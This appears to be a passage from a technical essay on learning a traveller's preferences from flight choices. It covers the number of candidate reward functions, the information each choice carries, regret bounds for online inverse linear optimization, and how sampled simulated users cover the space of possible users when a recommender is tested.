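Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, show how much features reduce this number. They place each object at a known point in a d-dimensional space and suppose that a person ranks objects by their distance from an ideal point. This model includes weighted sums as a special case and can also express a preference for midday departures. The number of possible rankings then grows like n^(2d), far slower than n!. By their formula, ten objects in two dimensions allow only 916 rankings.

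Real weights need not fall on five levels. If they can take any value, there are infinitely many candidates, but a finite list can still come close to all of them. *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations* (Dewasurendra, 2026) uses a standard bound for d features: a list of (1 + 2/ε)^d candidates is enough to have one within distance ε of every weight vector of length at most 1. With ε = 0.1, this is about 194,000 candidates for four features and 38 billion for eight. Halving ε multiplies the eight-feature count by about 200.

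### What the growth makes expensive

A laptop can do an exact Bayesian update over 390,624 candidates in well under a second. The assistant scores three flights under each candidate, which takes about nine million multiplications for eight features.

Testing a language model as the assistant takes much more computation, because the model has to read the earlier rounds and the new flights before every recommendation. With 100 test sets after each of five rounds, and three repetitions with different random option sets, each simulated user requires 1,500 recommendations. All 390,624 users would require about 586 million, which would take 68 days at 100 recommendations per second, and each model would need its own run. Qiu and colleagues sampled at most 1,000 users for each number of features, which limits the total to 1.5 million recommendations, or about four hours at the same speed.

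Exact updating also becomes impractical when the representation is rich enough. At a billion candidates per second, a computer would need about 460 million years for one pass through the 1.5 × 10²⁵ candidates that include interactions.

### Approximate beliefs

An assistant can store a random sample of candidates instead of the full list. If the sample comes from the posterior, the error in its average depends on the sample size and the spread of the weights, not on how many candidates exist. Keeping the sample useful as choices come in is harder. Suppose an assistant draws 1,000 candidates from the prior and deletes those that each choice contradicts. If every choice leaves a third of them, about four remain after five rounds, and soon there may be none. The assistant therefore has to generate new candidates that fit all the choices so far, for example by making small random changes to those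 that remain.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) used a fixed list of one million candidates for a flight-shopping task with 20 features and updated the probability of each one exactly. Allowing five levels for each feature would have given about 95 trillion candidates. Every simulated user's reward function was on the list. If a real user's were missing, the assistant could at best settle on a similar one.

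Keeping a separate belief about each feature reduces the count much further, to 5d numbers, or 40 for eight features. Qiu and colleagues used this form to measure a language model's beliefs about a user. They asked the model about one feature at a time, on a scale of 1 to 5, and multiplied the resulting probabilities. Multiplying assumes that learning about one feature gives the assistant no information about the others, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption.

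Suppose the assistant has learned that the user cares about either price or duration but not both, so the weights (−1, 0) and (0, −1) each have a probability of one half. If the assistant stores a separate belief about each weight, it records only that the price weight is equally likely to be −1 or 0, and likewise for duration. Multiplying these beliefs gives four candidates a probability of one quarter each, including (−1, −1) and (0, 0), a user who cares about neither, both of which the assistant had already ruled out.

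The average weights are still (−0.5, −0.5), so the next recommendation does not change, but the next update can go wrong. If two flights cost the same and the user picks the slower one, duration cannot matter to them. An assistant with the full posterior concludes that price must matter. An assistant with separate beliefs about price and duration also learns that duration doesn't matter, but it still assigns only a one-half probability to price mattering, because it has lost the link between the two.

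### The fewest choices that could identify a user

The exponential number of candidates is a problem for an experimenter who wants to test every possible user. An assistant serving one user has an easier task, because each choice the user makes can rule out a large share of the candidates.

Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit halves a list of equally probable candidates. A choice among three options provides at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Identifying one of 544 equally probable preferences takes 9.1 bits, and identifying one of 384,064 takes 18.6.

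Counting the possible sequences of picks gives the same limit. Five rounds with three options each can produce only 3⁵ = 243 sequences, too few to give each of the 544 preferences its own. Six rounds can produce 729, so full identification needs at least six rounds for four features. For eight features it needs at least 12, because 11 rounds can produce only 177,147 sequences and 12 can produce 531,441. Each extra feature multiplies the number of preferences by about five but adds only about one and a half rounds to this minimum.

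An actual assistant will usually need more rounds, because a pick carries the full 1.58 bits only if the assistant considered all three flights equally likely to be picked. Some preferences are also unusually hard to separate. The number of stops has only three values, so a difference in stops is at least 0.5. For a user with weights of −1 on stops and −0.5 on price, even the largest saving is worth only 0.5. This user therefore never prefers a flight with more stops, and looks almost the same as someone who cares about stops alone. When two flights have the same number of stops, the user who also cares about price always takes the cheaper one, while the other chooses at random. Ten picks of the cheaper flight in a row would make random choice very improbable, but would not rule it out.

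Mistakes further reduce the information in each choice. If a softmax chooser picks the better of two flights 92% of the time, each choice gives at most 0.60 bits about which flight is better. At 77%, it gives at most 0.22 bits. If every comparison were that unreliable, identifying one of 544 preferences from the choices alone would take at least about 40 comparisons, compared with ten for a strict maximiser.

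### Chosen and random comparisons

Whether an assistant can get close to these minimums depends heavily on who selects the options. Jamieson and Nowak studied this for learning a person's complete ranking of n objects. In each comparison, the person picks whichever of two objects is closer to their ideal point. The points equally far from both objects form a boundary, and the choice shows which side the ideal point is on. Together, the boundaries divide the space into cells, one for each possible ranking.

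Their algorithm takes the objects one at a time and asks about a pair only if its boundary crosses the region where the ideal point may still lie. It infers the other answers from earlier ones. When the k-th object arrives, it can be compared with k − 1 earlier objects, but the chance that the algorithm needs to ask about a given pair is on the order of 1/k². On average this leaves about 1/k new questions per object, up to a factor that depends on d, so the total over n objects grows like d log n.

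Random comparisons are much less efficient. They identify the ranking only if they include every boundary of the person's cell, and every cell has at least d boundaries. If an experimenter draws m of the N possible comparisons at random, the chance of including d particular ones is about (m/N)^d.

A set of 100 flights with four features each contains 4,950 pairs. By Jamieson and Nowak's count of possible rankings, no method can guarantee finding the complete ranking with fewer than 45 comparisons. If the pairs are chosen at random, even a 50% chance of finding it requires about 4,160 comparisons, or 84% of all pairs.

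The result for chosen comparisons is an average over all possible rankings. In two or more dimensions, some arrangements of objects require at least n − 1 questions, whatever the method. The result also assumes that the person never makes a mistake. Jamieson and Nowak have a version that tolerates some wrong answers and finds a ranking that is probably approximately right, using on the order of d log² n comparisons.

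Kumar, Singla and colleagues (2020), in *Average-case Complexity of Teaching Convex Polytopes via Halfspace Queries*, extended the comparison to a teacher who already knows the answer and selects the most useful examples. Such a teacher needs only about d examples on average, however many questions are possible. The teacher only needs to show the boundaries closest to the learner's target, which for a traveller are the pairs of flights that were hardest to decide between. A user who wanted an assistant to learn quickly could point out those pairs instead of flights they obviously love or hate.

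### Predicting choices and recovering weights

Random comparisons do so badly at recovering a complete ranking because the ranking includes every close call. An assistant that only has to predict most of the user's choices can learn from random comparisons quite efficiently. In *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) model the reward as a weighted sum with nonnegative weights that add up to 1, and they treat predicting choices and recovering the weights as separate goals.

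When users make no mistakes, random pairs are enough for prediction. The number of pairs needed to keep the error rate below ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, grows like:

(1/ε) · (d + log(1/δ))

Twice as many features therefore require at most about twice as many pairs, even though the number of candidates is squared.

When users make mistakes, the number of pairs needed for prediction can grow exponentially with 1/ε. This worst case arises when the two options in every pair are almost equally good, so the answers are close to coin tosses. Ge and colleagues show that the problem becomes manageable if the pairs are sufficiently spread out and near-ties are not too common. Their result covers the softmax formula.

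Recovering the weights from random pairs may be impossible even if users make no mistakes. If one flight in every pair is better on all features, everyone picks it whatever their weights, so the choices contain no information about trade-offs. Softmax noise again makes the weights easier to infer. If the pairs also vary in every direction, the error in the estimated weights shrinks in proportion to √(d/n) for n pairs.

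An assistant that can design its own pairs does not need this help, because it can use a method from Ge and colleagues that works like a binary search. Each question roughly halves the remaining range of one weight, and the number of questions grows like d log(√d/ε), where d is the number of features and ε is the allowed distance from the true weights. With exact halving, finding all the weights to within a distance of 0.05 takes about 15 questions for four features and 42 for eight.

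If users make mistakes, the method repeats each question and takes the majority answer. The number of repetitions needed depends on how close the options are. When the user picks the better flight 77% of the time, nine repetitions give the right majority about 96% of the time. When the user picks it only 55% of the time, reaching 95% takes about 270 repetitions. The method therefore stops refining a weight when the answers are too evenly split. Repeating a question only helps if users don't just give the answer they remember giving the first time.

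### Choosing the next question

In practice, an assistant with a posterior can look for the question whose answer it expects to learn most from. Mindermann and colleagues score each question by its expected information gain:

gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty about the answer if the reward function were known

Both terms are measured in bits. The second term removes the uncertainty that comes from randomness in the user's choices. Without it, the assistant might keep asking about identical flights, because it can never predict which one the user will take.

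After its two rounds, the worked example with price and duration left three preferences with a probability of 1/3 each: price alone, price twice as much as duration, and both equally. Consider four possible next questions:

| Next option set, as (price, duration) | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.5) or (0.8, 0.5) | 0 bits |
| (0.5, 0.2) or (0.5, 0.8) | 0.32 bits |
| (0.3, 0.6) or (0.5, 0.3) | 0.92 bits |
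| (0.1, 0.9), (0.2, 0.6) or (0.5, 0.2) | 1.58 bits |

All three users would take the cheaper flight in the top row, so that choice doesn't help tell them apart. In the next row, two of the users take the faster flight and the one who cares only about price chooses at random. The pair with a trade-off separates the user who cares equally about both features from the other two. The set of three flights identifies the user with a single choice, because each user prefers a different flight.

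Finding the best question can itself take a lot of computation. In the task that Mindermann and colleagues studied, a designer picks from a small set of reward functions according to the behaviour each would produce. A pool of 100 reward functions contains about 75 million sets of five, so they built each set greedily, adding whichever reward function raised the expected gain most, which takes about 500 evaluations. In tests with simulated designers, this did as well as a search through 10,000 random sets and substantially better than asking a random question, by a margin that grew over time. They suggest that a random question is unlikely to reduce the little uncertainty that remains after many answers, which fits Jamieson and Nowak's result.

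The assistant lacks this control in the flight task, where the option sets are random, and on an ordinary booking site, where they depend on the user's destination.

### Recommending well without knowing the weights

An assistant that cannot choose the options may still recommend well. Theorists measure this by regret, the total reward the user would lose over all rounds by following the assistant's recommendations instead of picking their own favourites. *Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms* (Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2021) studies a map service that recommends a route and then sees which route the driver takes. As in the flight task, the feedback shows only which option the user considered best, not how good any option was. Other researchers call this problem online inverse linear optimization.

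For a finite list of candidates, a simple vote limits the number of mistakes the assistant makes. Each candidate starts with one vote, which counts toward every option it scores highest. The assistant recommends the option with the most votes. After the user picks, the assistant removes every candidate that did not score the user's pick highest. It then doubles the votes of the remaining candidates that did not also score the recommendation highest.

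The total number of votes never rises, because the recommended option had at least as many votes as the one the user picked. The user's true reward function is never eliminated, and its votes double with each mistake. After m mistakes it has 2^m votes out of a total of at most 624, so m cannot exceed log₂ 624, or about 9.3. The assistant therefore makes at most nine mistakes, however many flights the user books and whatever options come up. For eight features the limit is 18.

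*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) introduced a logarithmic limit of this kind, and *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (2026) states it as log₂ of the number of candidates. A simpler majority rule can make a number of mistakes proportional to the number of candidates. The limit of nine does not automatically apply to the Bayesian Assistant, because it does not use the voting rule that gives that limit.

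With continuous weights, an assistant can make infinitely many tiny mistakes, so the useful question is how much they cost in total. Suppose the assistant relies on estimated weights ŵ and recommends x̂, but the user picks x. The true weights w score x at least as high as x̂, and the estimate scores x̂ at least as high as x. Together these give:

(w − ŵ) · (x − x̂) ≥ 0

The assistant can discard all weights that violate this inequality. Gollapudi and colleagues slightly enlarge the remaining region and place the estimate at its centre of gravity, so that every mistake with significant regret removes at least a fixed share of the region's volume. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2025) explains that over T rounds the volume can shrink by a factor of only about T^d before the remaining mistakes each add less than 1/T to the regret. The total regret therefore grows like d log T.

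This argument explains why an assistant can recommend well from option sets that nobody chose to be informative. The assistant always learns something from a mistake that leaves the user much worse off, so option sets that teach it nothing can do the user little harm. The weights may remain unknown in ways that have not yet mattered to the quality of its recommendations. *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (Oki and Sakaue, 2026) gives this as a reason to judge an assistant by its regret instead of by how accurately it recovers the weights.

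A total that grows like d log T is small, but it keeps growing with T. Gollapudi and colleagues also found a limit that does not depend on T, though it grows exponentially with the number of features. Several papers in 2026 removed this trade-off. Dewasurendra ran the vote at many levels of precision at once and obtained a limit proportional to d. However, the vote needs a list of candidates at each level, so the computing time grows exponentially instead.

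Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret*, reached the same order without any list of candidates. An AI system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro found the main result with no human input beyond the initial prompt. The method stores one estimate of the weights and a d × d matrix H that records how much it has learned in each direction. After a mistake, it updates H and then moves the estimate:

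new estimate = old estimate + α · H⁻¹v

Here v is the difference between the picked and the recommended option, scaled to length 1, and α is a fixed step size. The steps are long in directions where the assistant has little information and short where it has a lot. Each update takes on the order of d² operations, so it would be fast even with 36 weights.

*Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026) then lowered the limit to the order of √d, but its method may be very slow. *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026) achieved the same order with an efficient method, in which the assistant withdraws an entry from H once the estimate has moved far from where it was when the assistant made that entry. The method's total regret stays below 13√d for any number of rounds, if the weights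 and the options are vectors of length at most 1.

No method can guarantee a total loss of lower order than √d. Suppose each weight is 1/√d or −1/√d with equal probability, and round i offers two options that differ only in feature i, which is 1 in one option and −1 in the other. Earlier rounds give no information about this feature's weight, so the assistant is wrong half the time, and each mistake adds 2/√d to the loss. Over d rounds, the expected loss is √d.

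Gupta and colleagues' limit on total loss is 26 for four features and about 37 for eight, while the number of candidates on the five-level scale rises from 624 to 390,624. These limits are of little use for short interactions. The worst possible recommendation on this scale adds a loss of 2, so the loss over five rounds can never exceed 10. With four features, the guarantee rules out nothing until after 13 rounds, and it matters most for an assistant that serves the same user for years.

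A limit on total regret also does not limit the number of mistakes, since each mistake may be smaller than the last. *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* (2026) shows that the number of mistakes is finite if the options have whole-number features and the best option is always better than the others by at least a fixed margin.

Most of these results assume a strict maximiser. Cai and colleagues relax this: the user's pick only has to be at least as good as the recommendation, which allows for a traveller who looks at the recommended flight and a few others but misses the best one. Sakaue (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization*, goes further and allows the user to pick something worse than the recommendation. If D is the total reward that the user loses through such slips and other suboptimal picks, the assistant's regret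 relative to the user's actual picks is at most on the order of:

√d + d^(1/4) · √D

A softmax chooser keeps making mistakes, so D grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and the part of the limit due to mistakes grows with the square root of D. After 100 times as many rounds, that part is ten times as large, and the average loss per round from it is a tenth of what it was. Going from four features to eight raises that part by about 19%.

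## What a random sample of simulated users covers

Qiu and colleagues also tested their assistants on flights with between two and eight features, adding arrival time, layover duration, cancellation policy and number of bags to the original four. For each number of features, they drew at most 1,000 simulated users at random. That limit is high enough to include every possible user when there are four features or fewer. If no user appears twice, the sample contains 32% of the possible reward functions for five features, 6.4% for six, 1.3% for seven and 0.26% for eight.

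The share of users sampled is a poor guide to what a test can show, although it is the simplest measure of coverage. A sample of 0.26% is enough to estimate average accuracy to within about one percentage point, but it can miss a small group of users completely, and many users outside it resemble nobody in it. The average also describes a population that the experimenter chose, which may not resemble real travellers.

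### Average accuracy

The standard error measures how far the average in a sample typically falls from the average over all users:

standard error = (σ / √n) · √((N − n) / (N − 1))

Here n is the number of users in the sample, N is the number of possible users, and σ is the standard deviation of accuracy across users.

Qiu and colleagues found that accuracy varied widely between users for every assistant. If the standard deviation is 20 percentage points, σ/√n is 0.63 points for 1,000 users. The second factor, which corrects for the share of the population already in the sample, is 0.82 for five features and 0.999 for eight, so the standard errors are 0.52 and 0.63 points. A sample of 1,000 users out of a billion would also have a standard error of 0.63 points, because population size hardly matters once the population is much larger than the sample.

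Comparisons between two assistants can be even more precise if both serve the same users. Some users are hard for any assistant, and this shared difficulty cancels out when one accuracy is subtracted from the other. If the difference between the assistants has a standard deviation of 12 points across 1,000 shared users, the standard error of the average difference is 0.4 points. With a separate sample of 1,000 users for each assistant, it would be 0.9 points.

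An experiment with simulated students shows the same pattern. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) studies a tutoring chatbot that answers each question in two of six teaching styles and learns from which answer the student picks. A language model plays each student from a written profile. One group of 350 students contained 11% of the 3,072 possible combinations of traits. In another group of 350, each student also had two of ten personal quirks, such as a dislike of numbered lists. If any two quirks can go with any combination of traits, there are 138,240 possible students, and this group contained 0.25% of them.

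Puech and colleagues scored their method by how much it reduced the avoidable loss from showing random pairs of answers. When they redrew the students and reran the method, the scores ranged from 42% to 47% for the first group and from 43% to 49% for the second. The estimates were about equally precise, although the first group included more than 40 times as large a share of its population as the second.

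Counting interactions instead of users can easily overstate the size of a sample. In another test, Puech and colleagues had 350 students arrive one after another, but the students shared only eight profiles. For a claim about students with other profiles, the sample size is closer to eight than to 350. If scores had a standard deviation of 20 points between profiles, the standard error would be about 7 points. Puech and colleagues state that their main confidence intervals keep the eight profiles fixed.

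In the tests with two to eight features, the error bars of Qiu and colleagues show variation across training runs and random seeds, not across users. Choosing a different 1,000 users would typically change their averages by less than a point, but it would matter more for a claim about a small group.

### Small groups and the worst-served user

A serious failure that affects few users may barely change the average. If an assistant's accuracy is 40 points lower for 0.3% of users, the overall average falls by 0.12 points, much less than the standard error. To notice the failure, the experimenter has to look at those users separately, and the sample has to include some of them.

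When a group makes up a share p of a large population, the chance that a random sample of n users misses it entirely is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

A random sample of 1,000 users has about a 5% chance of missing a group that makes up 0.3% of the population. As a rule of thumb, a sample of n users has at least a 95% chance of including a member of any group with a share above 3/n. For eight features, 0.3% of the population is about 1,170 reward functions. The experimenter would need about 30,000 users to have the same chance of including a group of 39 reward functions, or 0.01% of the population. Testing that many users would take more than five days at 1,500 recommendations per user and 100 recommendations per second.

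A sample can also include a group but have too few of its members to measure how well the assistant serves them. A group that makes up 1% of users contributes about ten people to a sample of 1,000. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of the group's average is more than 6 points, ten times that of the overall average.

By the same formula, the sample has a 95% chance of including at least one user from the worst-served 0.3%, so the experimenter can be fairly confident that few users do worse than the worst one in the sample. But the sample has only a 0.26% chance of including the single worst-served user among the 390,624, and the formula doesn't limit how badly that user might do.

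### Distance to the nearest sampled user

An assistant that works well for one user will probably work well for another with almost the same preferences. A sample could therefore be useful for users outside it, if most of them have preferences similar to those of someone in the sample.

For strict maximisers, only the ratios between the weights matter, so the angle between two users' weights is a natural measure of how far apart they are. On price and duration, the weights (−1, 0) are 27 degrees from (−1, −0.5) and 45 degrees from (−1, −1). If the feature differences between two flights are equally likely to point in any direction, the probability that two users disagree on a pair of flights is the angle between their weights divided by 180 degrees. Users 30 degrees apart then disagree on one pair in six.

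Suppose that the sampled users' weights point in directions drawn uniformly from all directions in d dimensions, with one dimension per feature. The directions within an angle θ of a given user form a spherical cap, the part of a sphere that a flat cut slices off. The cap's share of the sphere is the probability that a sampled user falls within that angle:

share(θ) = ∫₀^θ sin^(d−2)(t) dt / ∫₀^π sin^(d−2)(t) dt

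With four features, this simplifies to (θ − sin θ cos θ)/π, with θ in radians. For 30 degrees it is 2.9%, so a given user has on average about 29 neighbours in a sample of 1,000. The number falls quickly as features are added:

| Features | Average number of sampled users within 30 degrees | Users with none |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 29 | almost 0% |
| 5 | 13 | almost 0% |
| 6 | 5.9 | 0.3% |
| 7 | 2.7 | 7% |
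| 8 | 1.3 | 28% |

Each extra feature cuts the number of neighbours per user by slightly more than half. With eight features, an experimenter would need about 23,000 users for each to have as many neighbours as in a sample of 1,000 users with four features.

The typical distance from a user to the nearest sampled user also grows, from about 8.5 degrees with four features to about 27 degrees with eight. Under the same assumption about flights, the two users would disagree on about 5% of pairs with four features and 15% with eight. With more features, the accuracy measured for the sampled user is therefore weaker evidence of the accuracy for the other user.

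This calculation treats every direction alike. Users on the five-level scale are less evenly spread, and for some of them the nearest sampled user is probably much further away.

### Users with simple tastes

In the version of the task with eight features, 16 of the 390,624 reward functions lie within 30 degrees of the reward function of a traveller who cares only about price. They are the two price-only functions, with weights of −1 and −0.5, and the 14 that combine a weight of −1 on price with a weight of 0.5 or −0.5 on one other feature. A random sample of 1,000 users has about a 4% chance of containing at least one of them.

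Travellers with simple tastes are rare in the sample because a random weight is zero only one time in five. The number of reward functions that depend on exactly k of d features is:

C(d, k) · 4ᵏ

C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose the k features, and each can have any of four nonzero weights. With eight features, 32 reward functions depend on exactly one feature and 448 on exactly two. Those 480 are 0.12% of the 390,624 reward functions.

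| Features | Users who care about at most two | Share of all users | Expected number tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 112 | 18% | 112 (all) |
| 5 | 180 | 5.8% | 58 |
| 6 | 264 | 1.7% | 17 |
| 7 | 364 | 0.47% | 4.7 |
| 8 | 480 | 0.12% | 1.2 |

With eight features, a random sample of 1,000 simulated users has a 29% chance of including nobody who cares about two features or fewer. Four reward functions describe a traveller who wants only a cheap and short flight, and the sample has about a 1% chance of including any of them. About 94% of the sample cares about five or more features, and about 168 users care about all eight.

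In a uniform sample, the average user cares about 3.2 features when flights have four and about 6.4 when they have eight. If an assistant's accuracy falls as features are added, the cause could therefore be that the flights are harder to compare or that the users' tastes are more complicated. An experimenter could separate the two by keeping the same users, for example ones who care only about price and duration, and adding features they ignore.

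### Which population the average describes

Testing an assistant on a random sample of simulated users estimates its performance for the population the sample came from. Qiu and colleagues gave every reward function the same probability. In a uniform sample, 40% of users prefer cheap flights, 40% prefer expensive ones, and 20% don't care about price. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that some preferences, such as one for lower prices, are probably more common among real people.

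Suppose an assistant's accuracy is 65% for users who prefer cheap flights, 55% for those who don't care and 40% for those who prefer expensive ones. If the three groups are equally common, its average accuracy is 53%. If 90% of real travellers prefer cheap flights, 8% don't care and 2% prefer expensive ones, its average accuracy for real travellers is about 64%. Testing more simulated users drawn equally from the three groups would make the 53% estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 64%.

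Differences of this kind are plausible for language models because they start with expectations about people. Qiu and colleagues found that Gemma 2 9B, an open language model, was less accurate for users whose preferences were far from its initial expectations. After five rounds, its accuracy fell by about 10 points for each unit of distance, after rescaling, between the user's weights and the weights it initially expected. If a model's expectations match real travellers, a uniform sample would understate its accuracy in practice.

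Drawing uniformly from the five-level scale does not give every distinct preference the same chance, because some preferences appear on the scale twice. With four features, 80 preferences do. They are 15% of the distinct preferences but receive 26% of the draws. If an assistant were 12 points more accurate for users with these preferences than for everyone else, the double counting would raise its average accuracy by 1.3 points, about twice the sampling error from 1,000 users. With eight features, the duplicated preferences are 1.7% of the distinct preferences and receive 3.4% of the draws.

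Continuous weights avoid the exact duplicates but raise the same issue. In *PREF-XAI*, Greco, Karolczak and colleagues (2026) designed a program that learns which explanations of an AI system's decision a person would find useful. Each explanation is an if-then rule, and a simulated user scores it by a weighted sum of criteria, such as which features the rule mentions, how many cases it covers and how short it is. To create a user, Greco and colleagues draw each weight uniformly between 0 and 1, then divide each by the total so that the weights add up to 1. They describe the result as a "broad spectrum" of preferences that avoids bias toward any criterion.

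The procedure treats the criteria equally, but it produces mostly moderate users and almost none who care mainly about one criterion. In the worked example, with 12 weights, one criterion can outweigh the other 11 combined only if its draw is larger than the sum of theirs. The probability that this happens for any criterion is 1/11!, or about one in 40 million. If every list of nonnegative weights adding up to 1 were equally likely, the probability would be about one in 170. Neither way of drawing the weights is obviously the right one.

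All the weights are also positive, so no simulated user prefers longer rules or is indifferent to a criterion. One version of the program estimates a user's weights by averaging 10,000 samples drawn uniformly from all the weights that fit the user's ranking. But the simulated users' weights are nearly equal more often than they would be under a uniform prior.

In the part of their study that uses numerical weights instead of written profiles, Puech and colleagues create 300 users in eight dimensions from one of four population models. In the first, users fall into two, four or eight types. In the second, users scatter around a shared centre in all directions. In the third, nearly all the variation lies in two directions, as it might if people who dislike long flights also dislike stops. The fourth, a control, has no shared structure.

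How well 300 simulated users cover the population depends on the population model. If there are eight equally common types, the sample will contain about 37 users of each, and the chance of missing a type is negligible. If the population has no structure, all directions are equally likely, so a new user has on average only 0.4 sampled users within 30 degrees, and 68% of new users have none.

The choice of population also affects the results. Puech and colleagues propose a method that uses earlier users' choices to serve later ones. It outperformed every method they compared it with in all 16 settings with shared structure. Its advantage was largest when users formed a few types and smallest when they scattered around a centre in all directions, so testing only the first kind of population would have led an experimenter to overestimate how much the method helps in the second.

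### Drawing users more evenly

Stratified sampling is one way to include small groups. The experimenter divides the population into groups and draws a set number of users from each. Qiu and colleagues used it to choose 48 of the 624 users with four features for an experiment in which people played the assistant. They grouped the users by the distance of their weights from zero (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) and drew from each group in proportion to its size.

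Stratifying in proportion to group size makes an average more precise only to the extent that accuracy differs between the groups. For strict maximisers, distance from zero is not an obvious way to form those groups. It puts a user with a single concern, (−1, 0, 0, 0), in the same group as one who cares about everything equally, (−0.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5), because both sets of weights are at a distance of 1. It also groups a user who wants cheap flights with one who has the opposite taste, but separates (−1, 0, 0, 0) from (−0.5, 0, 0, 0), which lead to the same choices.

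Grouping users by how many features they care about would solve the problem of simple users. With eight features, an experimenter could test all 32 users who care about one feature and 138 from each of the other seven groups, 998 in total. The experimenter would then weight each group's result by its share of a uniform population to estimate that population's average. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 20 points within each group, the standard error of the overall average rises from 0.63 to 0.85 points, but each of the seven sampled groups gets its own estimate with a standard error of 1.7 points or less. However, the experimenter must know in advance which groups matter.

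The experimenter can more simply remove duplicates by listing each distinct preference once and drawing from that list. This corrects the double counting for strict maximisers, but it is a mistake for softmax choosers with a known β, because they behave differently when their weights double. The remaining preferences may still be unevenly spread, and some may be more common among real users than others.

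Economists have long faced a similar sampling problem when predicting what share of a population will buy a product. They need to average the choice probabilities over all the tastes in the population, and this average usually has no exact formula. Train, in *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation*, describes how researchers estimate it by simulation. A computer draws a set of tastes, calculates the choice probabilities for each and averages them.

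Independent random draws cluster in some places and leave gaps in others. Quasi-random draws follow a pattern that spreads them more evenly. A common one is the Halton sequence, which in its simplest form begins 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, 5/8, 3/8, 7/8. New points fall between the earlier ones. When there are several features, each gets its own sequence based on a different prime number. This covers each feature well on its own, but not necessarily the combinations. *Scrambled Halton Sequences* notes that coverage deteriorates rapidly in high dimensions and proposes rearranging the sequences to counter this.

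Other patterns, called nets, spread the points over combinations from the start. For example, a net can place four points in a square so that each quadrant, each of four equal vertical strips and each of four equal horizontal strips contains exactly one point.

Sándor and Train compared these methods in *Quasi-Random Simulation of Discrete Choice Models* (2004), using survey data from 538 customers who chose between vehicles with petrol, electric and hybrid engines. Their model had five tastes that varied between customers. Their benchmark was the average of ten estimates with 10,000 independent draws per customer. With 64 independent draws, the typical simulation error was 45% of an estimate's standard error. Halton sequences of the same length reduced it to between 20% and 22%, and the best net reduced it to 15%. Matching that net took eight times as many independent draws.

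A similar design could balance a sample of simulated users across features. With eight features, a set of 625 users can include every combination of weights on any three features exactly five times. But this mainly improves estimates of averages, which 1,000 random users already estimate well. A balanced sample would still contain about one simple user in 800, because it matches the proportions of the uniform population more closely than a random sample does. And no set of 1,000 users can include someone close to every possible user in eight dimensions.

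### Matching a known population

If the experimenter knows how common each preference is among real users, the simplest solution is to draw simulated users with those probabilities. If the tests are already complete, the experimenter can reweight the results by multiplying each simulated user's result by the share of real users with the same preferences, divided by their share of the sample. In the earlier example, 90% of real travellers preferred cheap flights, compared with 40% of the sample, so each simulated user with that preference would get a weight of 2.25. The weights would be 0.4 for users who don't care about price and 0.05 for those who prefer expensive flights.

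Reweighting makes an estimate less precise, because it relies more on some users than on others. A standard measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

In this example, 1,000 users count for about 486. The loss multiplies across features, so if real travellers were just as lopsided on all eight features, independently, the effective sample size would be about three. Nearly all of the 1,000 users would have some taste that real travellers rarely have, so their results would get very little weight. Drawing new users from the right population would be much better than reweighting the old ones.

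Both methods require an estimate of the real population. Fox, Kim and colleagues (2011), in *A simple estimator for the distribution of random coefficients*, show how to get one from choice data. They fix a list of consumer types in advance, each with its own weights, and calculate the probability that each type would make each choice. As in the mixed logit model, the predicted share of people who choose an option is the average of these probabilities, weighted by each type's fraction of the population. They then use least squares to find the fractions that best fit the observed choices, requiring them to be nonnegative and sum to 1. Because the predicted share is linear in the fractions, a computer can always find the best fit. The 624 users of the flight task could serve as the types, although strict maximisers with choice-equivalent weights would have to share one fraction.

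Fox and colleagues tested the method on simulated consumers whose tastes for two features followed a complicated distribution. Each consumer chose one of ten products or bought nothing. With 10,000 consumers, the typical error in the estimated distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.19 with nine types and 0.043 with 36. But it rose to 0.091 with 49 types, because the larger grids of types did not contain the points of the smaller ones. Fox and colleagues call this sensitivity to the choice of types the method's main disadvantage.

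They also tried choosing the types at random, which worked much worse than an even grid. With few types, a random list may miss parts of the space where many real consumers are. In their experience, Halton sequences and similar patterns tended to do better than even grids. *A Simple Nonparametric Approach to Estimating the Distribution of Random Coefficients* later proved that estimates based on a fixed grid approach the true distribution as the data grows.

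The number of types grows exponentially with the number of features, which limits both the method and the tests. With nine grid points per feature, there are 81 types for two features and about 43 million for eight. An experimenter with eight features would have to use a coarser grid or assume that most people care about only a few of the features.

### Searching for the worst-served user

Random draws can't reliably show how badly an assistant can fail. An experimenter can instead start from the worst-served users in a sample and change one weight at a time, moving to whichever new user the assistant serves worst. With eight features, each user has at most 32 neighbours who differ in one weight. Testing all 32 takes 48,000 recommendations, or about eight minutes at 100 per second. The search can stop at a user who is served worse than all their neighbours but better than some user elsewhere,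 so it helps to repeat it from several starting points.

Symmetry can reduce the number of simulated users needed to test the Bayesian Assistant. If high and low feature values are equally common among the flights, an assistant with a uniform prior serves a user who likes expensive flights as well, on average, as an otherwise identical user who likes cheap ones. The experimenter needs to test only one user from each set that differs only in whether they prefer high or low feature values, which reduces the number of users for eight features from 390,624 to 6,560.

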